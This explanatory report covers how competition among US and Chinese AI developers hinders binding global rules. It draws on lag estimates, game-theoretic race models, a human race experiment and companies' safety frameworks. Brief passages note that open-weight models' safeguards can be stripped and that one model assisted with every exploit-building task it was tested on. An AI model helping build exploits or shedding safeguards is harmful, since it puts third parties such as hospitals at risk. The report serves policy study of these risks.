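# Disordered competition among AI companies and the obstacles it poses to global AI rules

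## What disorderly AI competition is, and why it matters for global rules

A few American companies and several dozen Chinese ones compete to build and sell AI systems, and both governments treat the contest as a matter of national strength. Few rules bind all the companies. Disorderly competition is rivalry like this, without shared rules on what competitors may do or without a way to enforce them. It matters most for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, because the harms people fear from those systems, such as large cyberattacks or a loss of human control, could easily cross borders. Global AI rules are obligations on the development or use of AI that apply across the main AI-producing countries, whether through a treaty, matching national laws or common standards. No binding global rules yet cover frontier AI, and many officials and developers partly blame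 competition for this. Others think competition does more good than harm, or doubt that new rules are needed.

### Two meanings of one phrase

Chinese officials have used "disorderly competition" in two senses. In August 2025 Zhang Kailin, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, told reporters that the government would "resolutely avoid disorderly competition or a 'follow-the-crowd' approach" in AI. Zhang was talking about wasted money. Fortune reported that policymakers feared a repeat of what happened in electric vehicles, where overcapacity added to falling prices across the economy. The agency wanted each province to develop AI according to its own resources and industries, without duplicating what its neighbours do. It did not want to slow AI down, and at the same briefing it promised more support for private companies, in the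 hope of producing more "dark horses", probably a reference to start-ups like DeepSeek.

Seven months earlier, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang had raised a different worry at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He compared AI to a car on an expressway, whose driver will not feel safe accelerating without knowing that the brake works. If countries descended into "a disorderly competition", he said, the result would be a "gray rhino", a large and visible danger that people ignore. This wording comes from the official English account, *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025), from the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American institute concerned with AI risk, gives the phrase as "reckless competition", which is closer to the point about brakes. Ding wanted the United Nations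 to play the central role in writing "strong and effective rules", and cited its record on nuclear safety and biosecurity.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a similar appeal on 16 September 2026. He said the states with the strongest AI capabilities should set up channels for exchanging information and agree on some common guardrails, to avoid a race to the bottom that might one day end in a global catastrophe. In *联合国秘书长警告AI风险* (2026), the Chinese financial newswire Cailian Press (财联社) contrasted his appeal with President Trump's statement two days earlier that the United States already had guardrails in place.

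The two problems need different remedies. A single government can do a lot to reduce duplicated investment within its own borders by steering money and talent. That may leave it with fewer idle data centres and stronger AI companies, but it would not slow the race abroad and might well speed it up. Racing without safety rules calls for limits that rivals in several countries accept together, and a way to check compliance. Those limits would not end price wars, since companies could all pass the same safety test and still undercut one another into bankruptcy. The problems are connected, though, because a company selling at a loss has less to spend on testing. From here on, "disorderly competition" means the race without shared rules, unless the economic sense is named.

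### Who competes, and how close they are

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the American frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also building models. The Chinese field is more crowded. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund and Z.ai out of Tsinghua University, while Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei all maintain their own model families. Even Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a model in June 2026 that was trained entirely on Chinese chips and reached the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, within the month. Gul adds that these companies compete as fiercely with one another as with their foreign rivals. With so many developers in China, an agreement among only three American companies would leave out dozens of capable ones.

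The two industries also sell differently. The leading American models are mostly closed, which means that users reach them through an interface the developer controls. Many Chinese models are open-weight, which means that the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone can download, run and modify the model. Publishing the weights can make business sense. When the Beijing company Moonshot AI unveiled its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, demand exceeded its computing power, and within three days it stopped taking new subscriptions. Krywko (2026) points out in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot could still spread K3 far beyond its own hardware, because other organisations could run the model on their own machines.

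The Chinese and US governments are also involved in this competition. Beijing has named AI as a driver of growth and a critical area of competition with the United States. Washington restricts the export of advanced chips and tests Chinese models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In late November 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another, might leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Associated Press, 2026) described both countries as continuing to race while voicing concern about the risks.

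Evaluators usually estimate in months how far a rival AI model trails the leading ones. They find an older leading model that performs about as well as the newer rival, and count the time between their release dates. Epoch AI, a research institute, uses an index that combines many tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) uses the agency's own evaluations, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses only hacking tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) give two more recent estimates.

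| What trails the frontier | When | Lag | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese models, general ability | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | April 2026 | about 8 months | CAISI |
| Best open-weight models, general ability | early 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai), general ability | July 2026 | about 6 months | CAISI |
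| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai), hacking | November 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Ergo (Amazon, open-weight) | 3 December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |

The tests differ from row to row, so the figures in that column can't be read as a steady trend. AISI, which used comparable measures, found that open models' lag in hacking skill had shrunk from the 6 to 10 months seen in most of 2025. It warned that this did not predict whether open models would match the large jumps that two closed models had made in April 2026.

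The size of the gap between Chinese and US AI models depends on how it is measured. In October 2026, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. CAISI's results show how such a small figure can arise and how it can mislead. On a public test of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 96. On an unpublished test, in which a model must rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Scores on the science test are already near the maximum, so it shows little difference between strong and very strong models.

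A month's lag also represents more progress than it used to. Epoch AI's index for the best models has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering. At that rate, the average 8-point gap between open and closed models in early 2026 would equal about seven months of progress. Epoch AI measured a lag of four months, so the best models were apparently improving faster than the trend. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On Kimi K3* that "the months are denser now", although he thought the gap had shrunk in months, to at least four and probably six for that model.

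New models arrive quickly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and by June it had gone through two more versions to reach Fable 5. A month later, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described how this upset American policymakers who had been reassured by estimates of a six-to-twelve-month lead. By early December, Moonshot had released K3.1 Pro, and Z.ai had followed GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3.

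These figures give a rough estimate of how much of its lead a company could lose by delaying a release for safety. On Raschka's measure, a leading company that held back a finished model for three months of extra testing might find an open-weight model of about equal strength on the market when it released its own. The loss could be smaller, because Mowshowitz judged K3 to be "somewhat distilled", and a rival that learns partly from the leader's released models cannot learn from one the leader has not released.

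### Why rivals may take too little care

An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. Publishing a model's weights produces both. Outsiders gain a cheap system they can run privately and study, and some safety research depends on having the weights. They also bear a risk, because AISI notes that once the weights are out, users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can neither monitor the copies nor withdraw them. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks that involved building software exploits. If a criminal uses a free copy to break into a hospital's network, the hospital is harmed by a decision it had no part in, after the developer has already gained a wider user base.

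In a race to the bottom, each competitor lowers its standards because the others do or might. CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese ones, but this could simply reflect different choices rather than a race. It would become a race to the bottom if an American developer began losing customers to GLM-5.2 and loosened its own filters in response, and Z.ai then loosened its filters further. Formal models of races show when to expect such a spiral, and in all of them it depends on each side reacting to the other.

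Rules could stop the spiral, but much depends on who can enforce them. No outside body can enforce a voluntary commitment, such as Anthropic's promise to take in embedded evaluators, who are outside examiners with access much like an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls for legislation requiring frontier developers to accept such evaluators. Under such a law, a company that removed its evaluators could face a penalty, whereas Anthropic today would face only embarrassment. A binding American law would still apply only within American jurisdiction, which limits its effect on companies such as Moonshot, whose engineers work in Beijing.

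That leaves a governance gap between the rules needed to manage shared risks and the rules that exist and are enforced. As a small example, the American agency CAISI reported weak safeguards in GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, but no rule common to the two countries obliges its developer, Z.ai, to do anything about them. The UN's scientific panel on AI said in June 2026 that the technology is "outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt", as quoted in UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* reports that Guterres told a UN meeting in Geneva the following month that companies were deploying AI faster than anyone, including its builders, could keep up with. The size of the gap depends on how serious one thinks the risks are, and someone who agrees with Trump that existing guardrails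 suffice will see little gap.

### From rivalry to missing rules

The argument that competition explains the lack of global rules has several steps, each open to dispute. Companies that fear being overtaken spend less time and money on safety than they would without rivals. Their earlier promises then become harder to keep, so they weaken them or add conditions. Legislators tend to build on what the industry already does, and they hear that strict rules would give a rival the lead, so they pass weak laws. Governments with weak laws at home have few common standards to propose in international negotiations, and each suspects that the others would use any agreement to catch up.

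Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputes part of the opening claim. Amodei accepts that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom, but thinks a "Race to the Top" can counteract it. Companies also compete for staff, and Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices drew them. Amodei writes that those companies almost always then take more interest in the practice. A chief executive's account of their own company's strategy deserves some skepticism, but the mechanism is plausible, and it works only because there are rivals to recruit from. Amodei also concedes that it works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

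Companies may also break commitments for reasons other than competition. A commitment may have been badly drafted, new evidence may have made it look pointless, or managers may have wanted revenue that they would have pursued even without rivals. Blaming competition requires showing that the company would have kept its commitment if the others had kept theirs. Laws on AI may also be sparse for other reasons. Legislators may sincerely believe that existing law is enough, and even those who want new rules struggle to write them for a technology that scientists do not yet understand well.

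The record suggests that at least some states want rules for AI. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for laws, "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems" to keep AI under human control, in a speech that MIRI quotes, and the United States and China have since moved to set up a hotline for AI incidents. Xue Lan, a senior figure in China's AI safety institute, said in April that the many regional and bilateral agreements on AI were "fragmented and not as effective as they should be". One reading is that states want rules, but rivalry keeps them from trusting one another enough to accept binding ones. A less charitable reading is that calling for rules is easy when nobody expects to be bound by them soon.

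Pressure to compete may also pass from governments to companies, as well as from companies to governments. Governments that see AI as a contest between nations pay for data centres, restrict chips and urge their companies on. If that is the stronger effect, better company promises would achieve little until states reached some agreement among themselves.

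## How a race lowers the safety that each competitor chooses

A game with two companies and two choices shows how rivals can end up less careful than either of them would like. Each company either restrains itself or races, without knowing what the other will do. Restraint here means taking the time that safety work needs. The numbers below are what a company earns, in arbitrary units.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
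|---|---|---|
| Company restrains | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 4 | 1 |

If its rival holds back, a company earns 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If its rival races, it earns 1 by racing and nothing by holding back. Each company earns more by racing in either case, so both race and earn 1 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither company can do better by changing only its own choice. This can happen even if neither company is reckless or misjudges the danger. A promise to hold back would not help much by itself, because each company would still gain by breaking it.

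This result depends on the payoff of 4 for racing alone. Suppose that racing alone earns only 2, because a rushed system may well fail and ruin the company that built it. A company that expects its rival to hold back then does better to hold back too, since 3 is more than 2, while a company that expects its rival to race still does better to race. Joint restraint and joint racing are both equilibria, and the game has become a stag hunt, named after a story in which two hunters must work together to catch a stag but either can catch a hare alone. The outcome depends on how much each company trusts the other to hold back. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint earns 3p on average and racing earns 2p + (1 − p), so restraint is better only when p is above one half.

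In a stag hunt, reassuring each other may be enough for companies to hold back, but in a prisoner's dilemma something has to change their earnings, such as a penalty for racing. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race between states to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is a stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma. It argues that the dangers of such a race make joint restraint worth more to each state than racing ahead alone. Someone who thinks those dangers are remote would value racing ahead alone more than joint restraint, which would make the race a prisoner's dilemma.

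### More teams, and degrees of safety

Companies usually choose a degree of safety, such as how many weeks to test and how many people to assign to testing, and they have more than one rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models both features. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety), and has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ. A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. When μ is large, differences in capability matter much more than anything a team could gain by reducing safety.

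The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team values a rival's success as much as its own when e = 0, and no more than a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose that no team knows any capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the real position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. The teams are all in the same position, so the task is to find a level s that no team would want to leave while the others stay there. Let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its score rises by ε, and because capabilities spread evenly over a range of length μ, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. A win is worth s to the team, and a rival's win is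 worth s(1 − e). Turning a rival's win into its own therefore gains the difference, se, and the expected gain from cutting safety is

ε × se/μ.

The cut also has a cost. The team would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases its AI is now less likely to succeed by ε, so it loses ε/n. Teams keep cutting while the gain exceeds the loss. They stop where se/μ = 1/n, which gives

s = μ/(ne),

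or full safety, s = 1, wherever that formula gives more than 1. This matches the solution that Armstrong and colleagues print.

When μ = 1 and e = 0.5, two teams choose s = 1/(2 × 0.5) = 1, and no disaster happens. Five teams choose s = 1/(5 × 0.5) = 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. Extra teams increase the risk because each team then has only a one-in-five chance of winning at its current level of safety. It has less to lose by making its own victory more dangerous, while cutting safety still raises its chance of winning by as much as before. Enmity has the same effect because n and e appear in the formula only as a product. Two teams that hate each other (e = 1) choose s = 0.5, the same as four teams at e = 0.5.

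Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that the number of companies matters. In their model, companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed, and the eventual winner's system is more likely to prove catastrophic.

More strangely, Armstrong and colleagues found that letting the teams learn about capabilities made disaster more likely. Their formulas give these chances of disaster at μ = 1 and e = 0.5.

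| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low, because cutting corners is then its best chance of winning. When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from a close runner-up. If the leader is ahead by Δ, the runner-up can overtake only by setting its safety Δ below the leader's safety, s. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between teams. Overtaking stops being worthwhile once the leader's safety is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level. At e = 0.5, a leader that is 0.5 ahead can choose full safety, but one that is 0.1 ahead chooses only 0.2. With greater enmity, the order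 of the last two rows of the table can reverse, but in every case the race is safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own.

Secrecy about progress can weaken cooperation between AI companies, so Armstrong's result does not show that they should keep their progress secret. Armstrong's teams choose once and never react to each other, so information can only show them when cutting corners is to their advantage. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. If a company can hide its newest capabilities for a while, it can build a bigger lead before its rival notices, so it is more tempted to abandon a slow joint pace. Companies that release a new model every few months resemble Fudenberg and Koh's companies more than Armstrong's teams, at least until one of them nears a finish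 line that ends the race.

### An experiment with people

These models describe what calculating players would do, and evidence about how people actually behave is more limited. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), ran role-play exercises in which people acted as companies and governments. In these exercises, races led companies to ignore or minimise safety. But role-play leaves a lot to the players' imagination, and they may act out the story they expect.

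In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han reported a more controlled test in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They adapted a race from a mathematical model that Han and colleagues had set out in *To regulate or not* (2019). They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test. The average age was 28, and 44 percent of those in the main analysis were South African.

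Each participant played a company in a technological race against one other participant. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and from then on had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it ran for nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

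Unsafe choices put the winner at risk of a setback that wiped out all of that player's earnings from the race. The risk was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Losers faced no risk at all. Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas give the average earnings of players who make the same choice in every round:

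| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At a maximum risk of 10 percent, playing Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players do slightly better than two Safe ones. At 60 and 90 percent, the payoffs form a stag hunt. Real players could also switch between Safe and Unsafe during the game. Against someone who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe round wins by half a step at very little risk, so always playing Safe is never a stable strategy in this game. At 90 percent, the stable strategy among the four that Fernández Domingos and Han compared is to start Safe and then copy the rival.

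The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and neither held up. They expected more Safe choices at 90 percent than at 60, but people chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time in both groups. They also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict their play, and found no such link. They had added the 10 percent group after seeing early results, and its members chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. That difference is modest but statistically significant. (One caption in the paper has it the wrong way round.)

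Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns, so these findings are more tentative than a confirmed prediction. The clearest is that people tended to match a rival's risk-taking. In the fullest regression, a player who had just played Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe if the rival had just played Unsafe. That would raise an even chance to 65 percent. In the regression the researchers had planned beforehand, which allows some pairs to be riskier than others throughout, the ratio drops to about 1.3 and narrowly misses statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both people were inclined to take risks anyway.

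The effect of lagging, which gives the paper its title, is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player had fallen behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This result is barely significant, and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out each player's first choice of the game. After choosing Unsafe, players who were ahead were, if anything, more likely than those behind to choose it again. Lagging players may also have chosen Unsafe for a reason that has little to do with catching up. Under the game's rules, losers could not suffer a setback, so a player who had given up on the prize could choose Unsafe for the higher pay in each round without risk.

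The experiment is weak evidence of how an AI company would behave. Every participant had a rival, so there is no group playing alone for comparison, and we can't tell how much of the risk-taking came from competition. The stakes were a few pounds, and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI accident could hurt millions of people who had no part in the decision. A company also has engineers who may object, customers who may leave and a reputation that lasts longer than a nine-round game. The most useful finding for AI is probably that people chose Unsafe more often than not even when the risk was 90 percent, which meant that a winner who had always played Unsafe would lose everything nine times in ten.

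AI models are not a good substitute for human players here. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven models play the same race and found no common strategy. Models that played Unsafe about equally often overall reacted quite differently to rivals and to falling behind. Some could state the rules but lost track of the score, and models' choices could change when the same game was worded differently.

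### Five conditions for a tragedy

Economists have seen rivals trap one another in other fields, and Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, proposes a common test for such cases. The title refers to working hours. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes predicted a fifteen-hour week within a century, and although productivity has grown severalfold since then, hours are still far above fifteen. Dasdan's explanation is that a company which used its gains to shorten the working day would lose customers to rivals that used theirs to produce more. All of them expand, even where owners and workers would both be better off if nobody did. Dasdan argues that AI development has the same structure and lists five conditions for it:

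1. Several independent actors make the decisions, and none can solve the problem alone.
2. Each actor either cooperates or defects, and one actor's defection harms the others.
3. Defection pays better whatever the others do.
4. Every actor is better off if all cooperate than if all defect.
5. Obstacles such as the lack of an authority, or of reliable checks, make agreements hard to enforce.

The third and fourth conditions, which economists call dominance and Pareto-inefficiency, together guarantee that universal defection is the only equilibrium and that everyone would prefer universal cooperation, as in the game with the 4. In earlier versions, Dasdan also counted it as proved that the bad outcome persists, but the version of November 2026 treats this as a hypothesis.

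AI easily meets the condition about numbers, with several leading American companies and dozens of Chinese ones. It mostly meets the condition about harm to others, although developers choose among degrees of safety rather than simply cooperating or defecting. Enforcement is also difficult because no world authority can punish a developer and outsiders find software hard to inspect, though large training runs depend on chips and data centres that are easier to see.

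It is much less certain that racing is the dominant strategy. Dasdan argues that a company which speeds up gains a decisive lead if its rivals hold back, and avoids obsolescence if they don't. This is plausible, but nobody has measured the payoffs, and Dasdan admits that AI may instead be a stag hunt, in which a company does best to hold back if its rivals do too. Racing could also be dominant for some competitors and not for others. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states choosing between racing to superintelligence and pausing. In some cases the leader prefers to pause, because it fears a catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees its only chance to overtake.

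Whether everyone would gain from joint restraint depends on how dangerous AI is. A company that expects to win, and to control what it builds, may prefer the race. Dasdan replies that a catastrophe would harm the winner too, that nobody knows in advance who will win, and that rivals may soon copy or steal a lead. But Dasdan concedes that this argument holds only if the danger is large and the competitors take it into account. A company that thinks the danger is near zero and expects great benefits from faster progress would not see the race as a tragedy. Dasdan's "Tragedy Index" scores AI at 3,981 and climate change at 1,000, but it does not settle the question because it rests on the author's own grades, and each step up in a grade multiplies the score by ten.

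Even if AI meets all five conditions, companies meet more than once, and that can rescue cooperation. Suppose they agree to restrain themselves until somebody is caught racing, and to race for ever after that. Dasdan shows that the agreement holds if

(1 − δ)G ≤ δψv.

Here G is what a company gains in one round by racing while the other restrains itself, and v is how much better joint restraint is than joint racing. δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a company gives to the next round compared with the present one, and ψ is the chance of catching a cheat. In the two-company game, G is 4 − 3 = 1 and v is 3 − 1 = 2. If cheats are always caught, restraint lasts as long as δ is at least one third, so even rather impatient companies could keep the agreement. If each act of cheating has only a one-in-ten chance of being caught, δ must be at least five sixths. Nobody has measured δ or ψ for AI companies.

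### Objections, and the assumptions they attack

Safety may not always slow a company down. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, suggested that developers have some incentive to take care, because a system that is unsafe in certain ways would not work well in practice. Armstrong's score c − s instead assumes that any increase in safety reduces speed. The commenter's point holds for the kinds of safety that customers notice. A business will not pay for an AI agent that deletes its files, so a developer that prevents this has a better product. Customers have much less reason to pay for precautions against a rare disaster that would fall mainly on other people, and few could tell whether a developer had taken them. Competition may therefore make AI systems more reliable while reducing the effort that goes into preventing catastrophes.

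A company also has selfish reasons to avoid a disaster, which could destroy it along with everyone else. The payoff of 4 in the two-company game may therefore be too high, because a company that races may ruin itself. Armstrong's model already includes this risk. A disaster leaves the winner with nothing, yet five teams still accept a 60 percent chance of one. Self-interest restrains the teams too little, because each considers the success it might lose but not the success it takes from the others. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that beyond a certain market size, companies race toward their goal even though they can expect reaching it to leave them worse off.

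Fudenberg and Koh show when self-interest alone would make AI companies hold back. In their model, safety research advances at a fixed speed, slower than the companies can go. Once the more capable company gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the danger is low, the only equilibrium is racing. When it is high, the only equilibrium is pacing, in which the companies hold back so that safety research can keep up. At levels in between, either can happen, as in a stag hunt.

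Suppose that two equal companies' profits grow by 20 percent a year if both develop AI as fast as they can, and by 10 percent if both go no faster than safety research. If the yearly chance of disaster is the same however far they get ahead of safety research, both do better by slowing down once that chance exceeds roughly 10 percent, which is the growth they give up. Even then, each might race if it expected the other to. A 10 percent yearly risk would be enormous in any other industry, and the public might want companies to slow down at a small fraction of it. The companies in this model ignore harm to anyone else because they care only about their own profits.

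The last objection is that an AI race need not have a single winner, which in Armstrong's model amounts to saying that e is small. Five teams at μ = 1 choose full safety if e is 0.2 or less, because a rival's success harms them so little. Roussel and colleagues similarly find that a mutual pause becomes easier to sustain when the winner's advantage shrinks. The objection has some support from the market, where rivals have been catching up with leading models within months. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that at most one side could win a race to superintelligence, but they note that some analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived.

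But fast imitation also keeps competitors close together, which makes a race more dangerous. Roussel and colleagues find that two states are most tempted to cut corners when they are evenly matched. In Armstrong's formula for the case where everyone's capability is public, s = Δ/e, the leader's level of safety (s) is its margin over its rival (Δ) divided by what it loses if the rival wins (e). If imitation halves both the margin and the loss, the leader is as careless as before.

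## What competition does to companies' own safety promises

In the race models, companies choose how careful to be while they are already competing. Many real developers have tried to settle part of that choice in advance by publishing a safety framework. The framework describes the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the precautions the company will take before it builds or releases such a model. METR, a research group that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve companies with a framework.

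Most of what these safety frameworks contain is voluntary. California and the European Union require some transparency about safety, and OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May to explain how it complies. Its own framework remains the foundation for managing the worst risks. A company can change the parts of its framework that go beyond the law whenever it chooses. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its framework, five of them in 2026, and Google DeepMind has issued four since May 2024.

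### Thresholds, tests and safeguards

A threshold describes an ability that calls for extra precautions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two, High and Critical, for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches High in hacking if, for example, it can carry out entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets by itself, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

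OpenAI tests its models against these thresholds during development and before release. It promises not to release a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For a Critical model, it also promises safeguards during development, and until it has specified those safeguards, it will "halt further development".

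Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) divides safeguards into measures against misuse, such as training a model to refuse and watching for suspicious accounts, and security that protects the model's weights from theft. Google grades its security on a scale from RAND, an American research institute. It also sets "alert thresholds" below the dangerous level, so that a model is less likely to reach that level unnoticed between tests. Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* attached a fixed list of controls to each future level of danger. Anthropic found these lists too rigid, and the 2026 version instead describes the "strong argument" for safety that a developer should be able to make.

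AI companies judge for themselves whether they have kept their safety promises. At OpenAI, a group of internal leaders recommends safeguards, management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the safety policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors.

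The three companies' promises differ most on AI that can do AI research. Such AI might produce dangerous new abilities faster than anyone can test for them.

| Company | Threshold | What the company promises at that point |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A superhuman AI researcher, or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months | To halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
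| Anthropic | AI that could replace all its researchers at up to five times the cost, or that plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress | To log and analyse its critical development work, attempt ambitious security projects and publish a risk report that outsiders review |
| Google | AI that can fully automate any of its AI research teams at about the same cost | To judge the remaining risk acceptable before release or high-risk internal use |

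OpenAI's promise to halt is the firmest of these, but it may not last. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported.

### Clauses about less careful rivals

OpenAI announced its rival clause in April 2025. The clause lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also remain more protective than the rival. The same revision loosened OpenAI's rule against releasing any model above "medium" risk and, according to Fortune (2025), made testing for large-scale disinformation something OpenAI would consider rather than require.

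In its framework, Google treats rivals' behaviour as an ordinary part of judging risk. "If other models are similarly capable and have few mitigations", Google reasons, releasing one more probably adds little danger. Google may also accept weaker security for a model if comparable public models have weaker security too. It considers its recommended security levels "of limited social utility" unless the whole field applies them. These clauses do not require Google to tell the public when a rival's lax safeguards have affected a decision.

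Anthropic made the largest change, in February 2026. By its own account, its earlier policy committed it to reducing its models' risks to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Of these recommendations, Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, points out that some of them used to be Anthropic's own commitments. Anthropic kept other commitments in full, and still promises filters, access controls and security against chemical and biological misuse regardless of what competitors do.

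Anthropic also added conditional commitments, which depend on what its rivals do. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, those that pass the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is under control. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will at least match their precautions, and delay if it has to. If a single competitor adopts a better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to catch up, but won't necessarily delay anything.

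Anthropic has not promised to delay when it is level with a rival whose safeguards are weak. Armstrong's and Roussel's models suggest that companies are most tempted to cut corners when competition is close, and close competition is likely because rivals are often only months apart. Anthropic added in April 2026 that it might pause even where none of its conditions applied. The current text says it would "strongly consider" this, which does not commit it to pausing.

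### The case for matching a careless rival

There is a serious argument for these clauses. Criminals will use whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards. If a weakly safeguarded model is already available, a second company that withholds an equally capable one hardly slows them down and loses its honest customers to the careless supplier. Anthropic adds that if a careful developer stopped while others went on, it would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models, and developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

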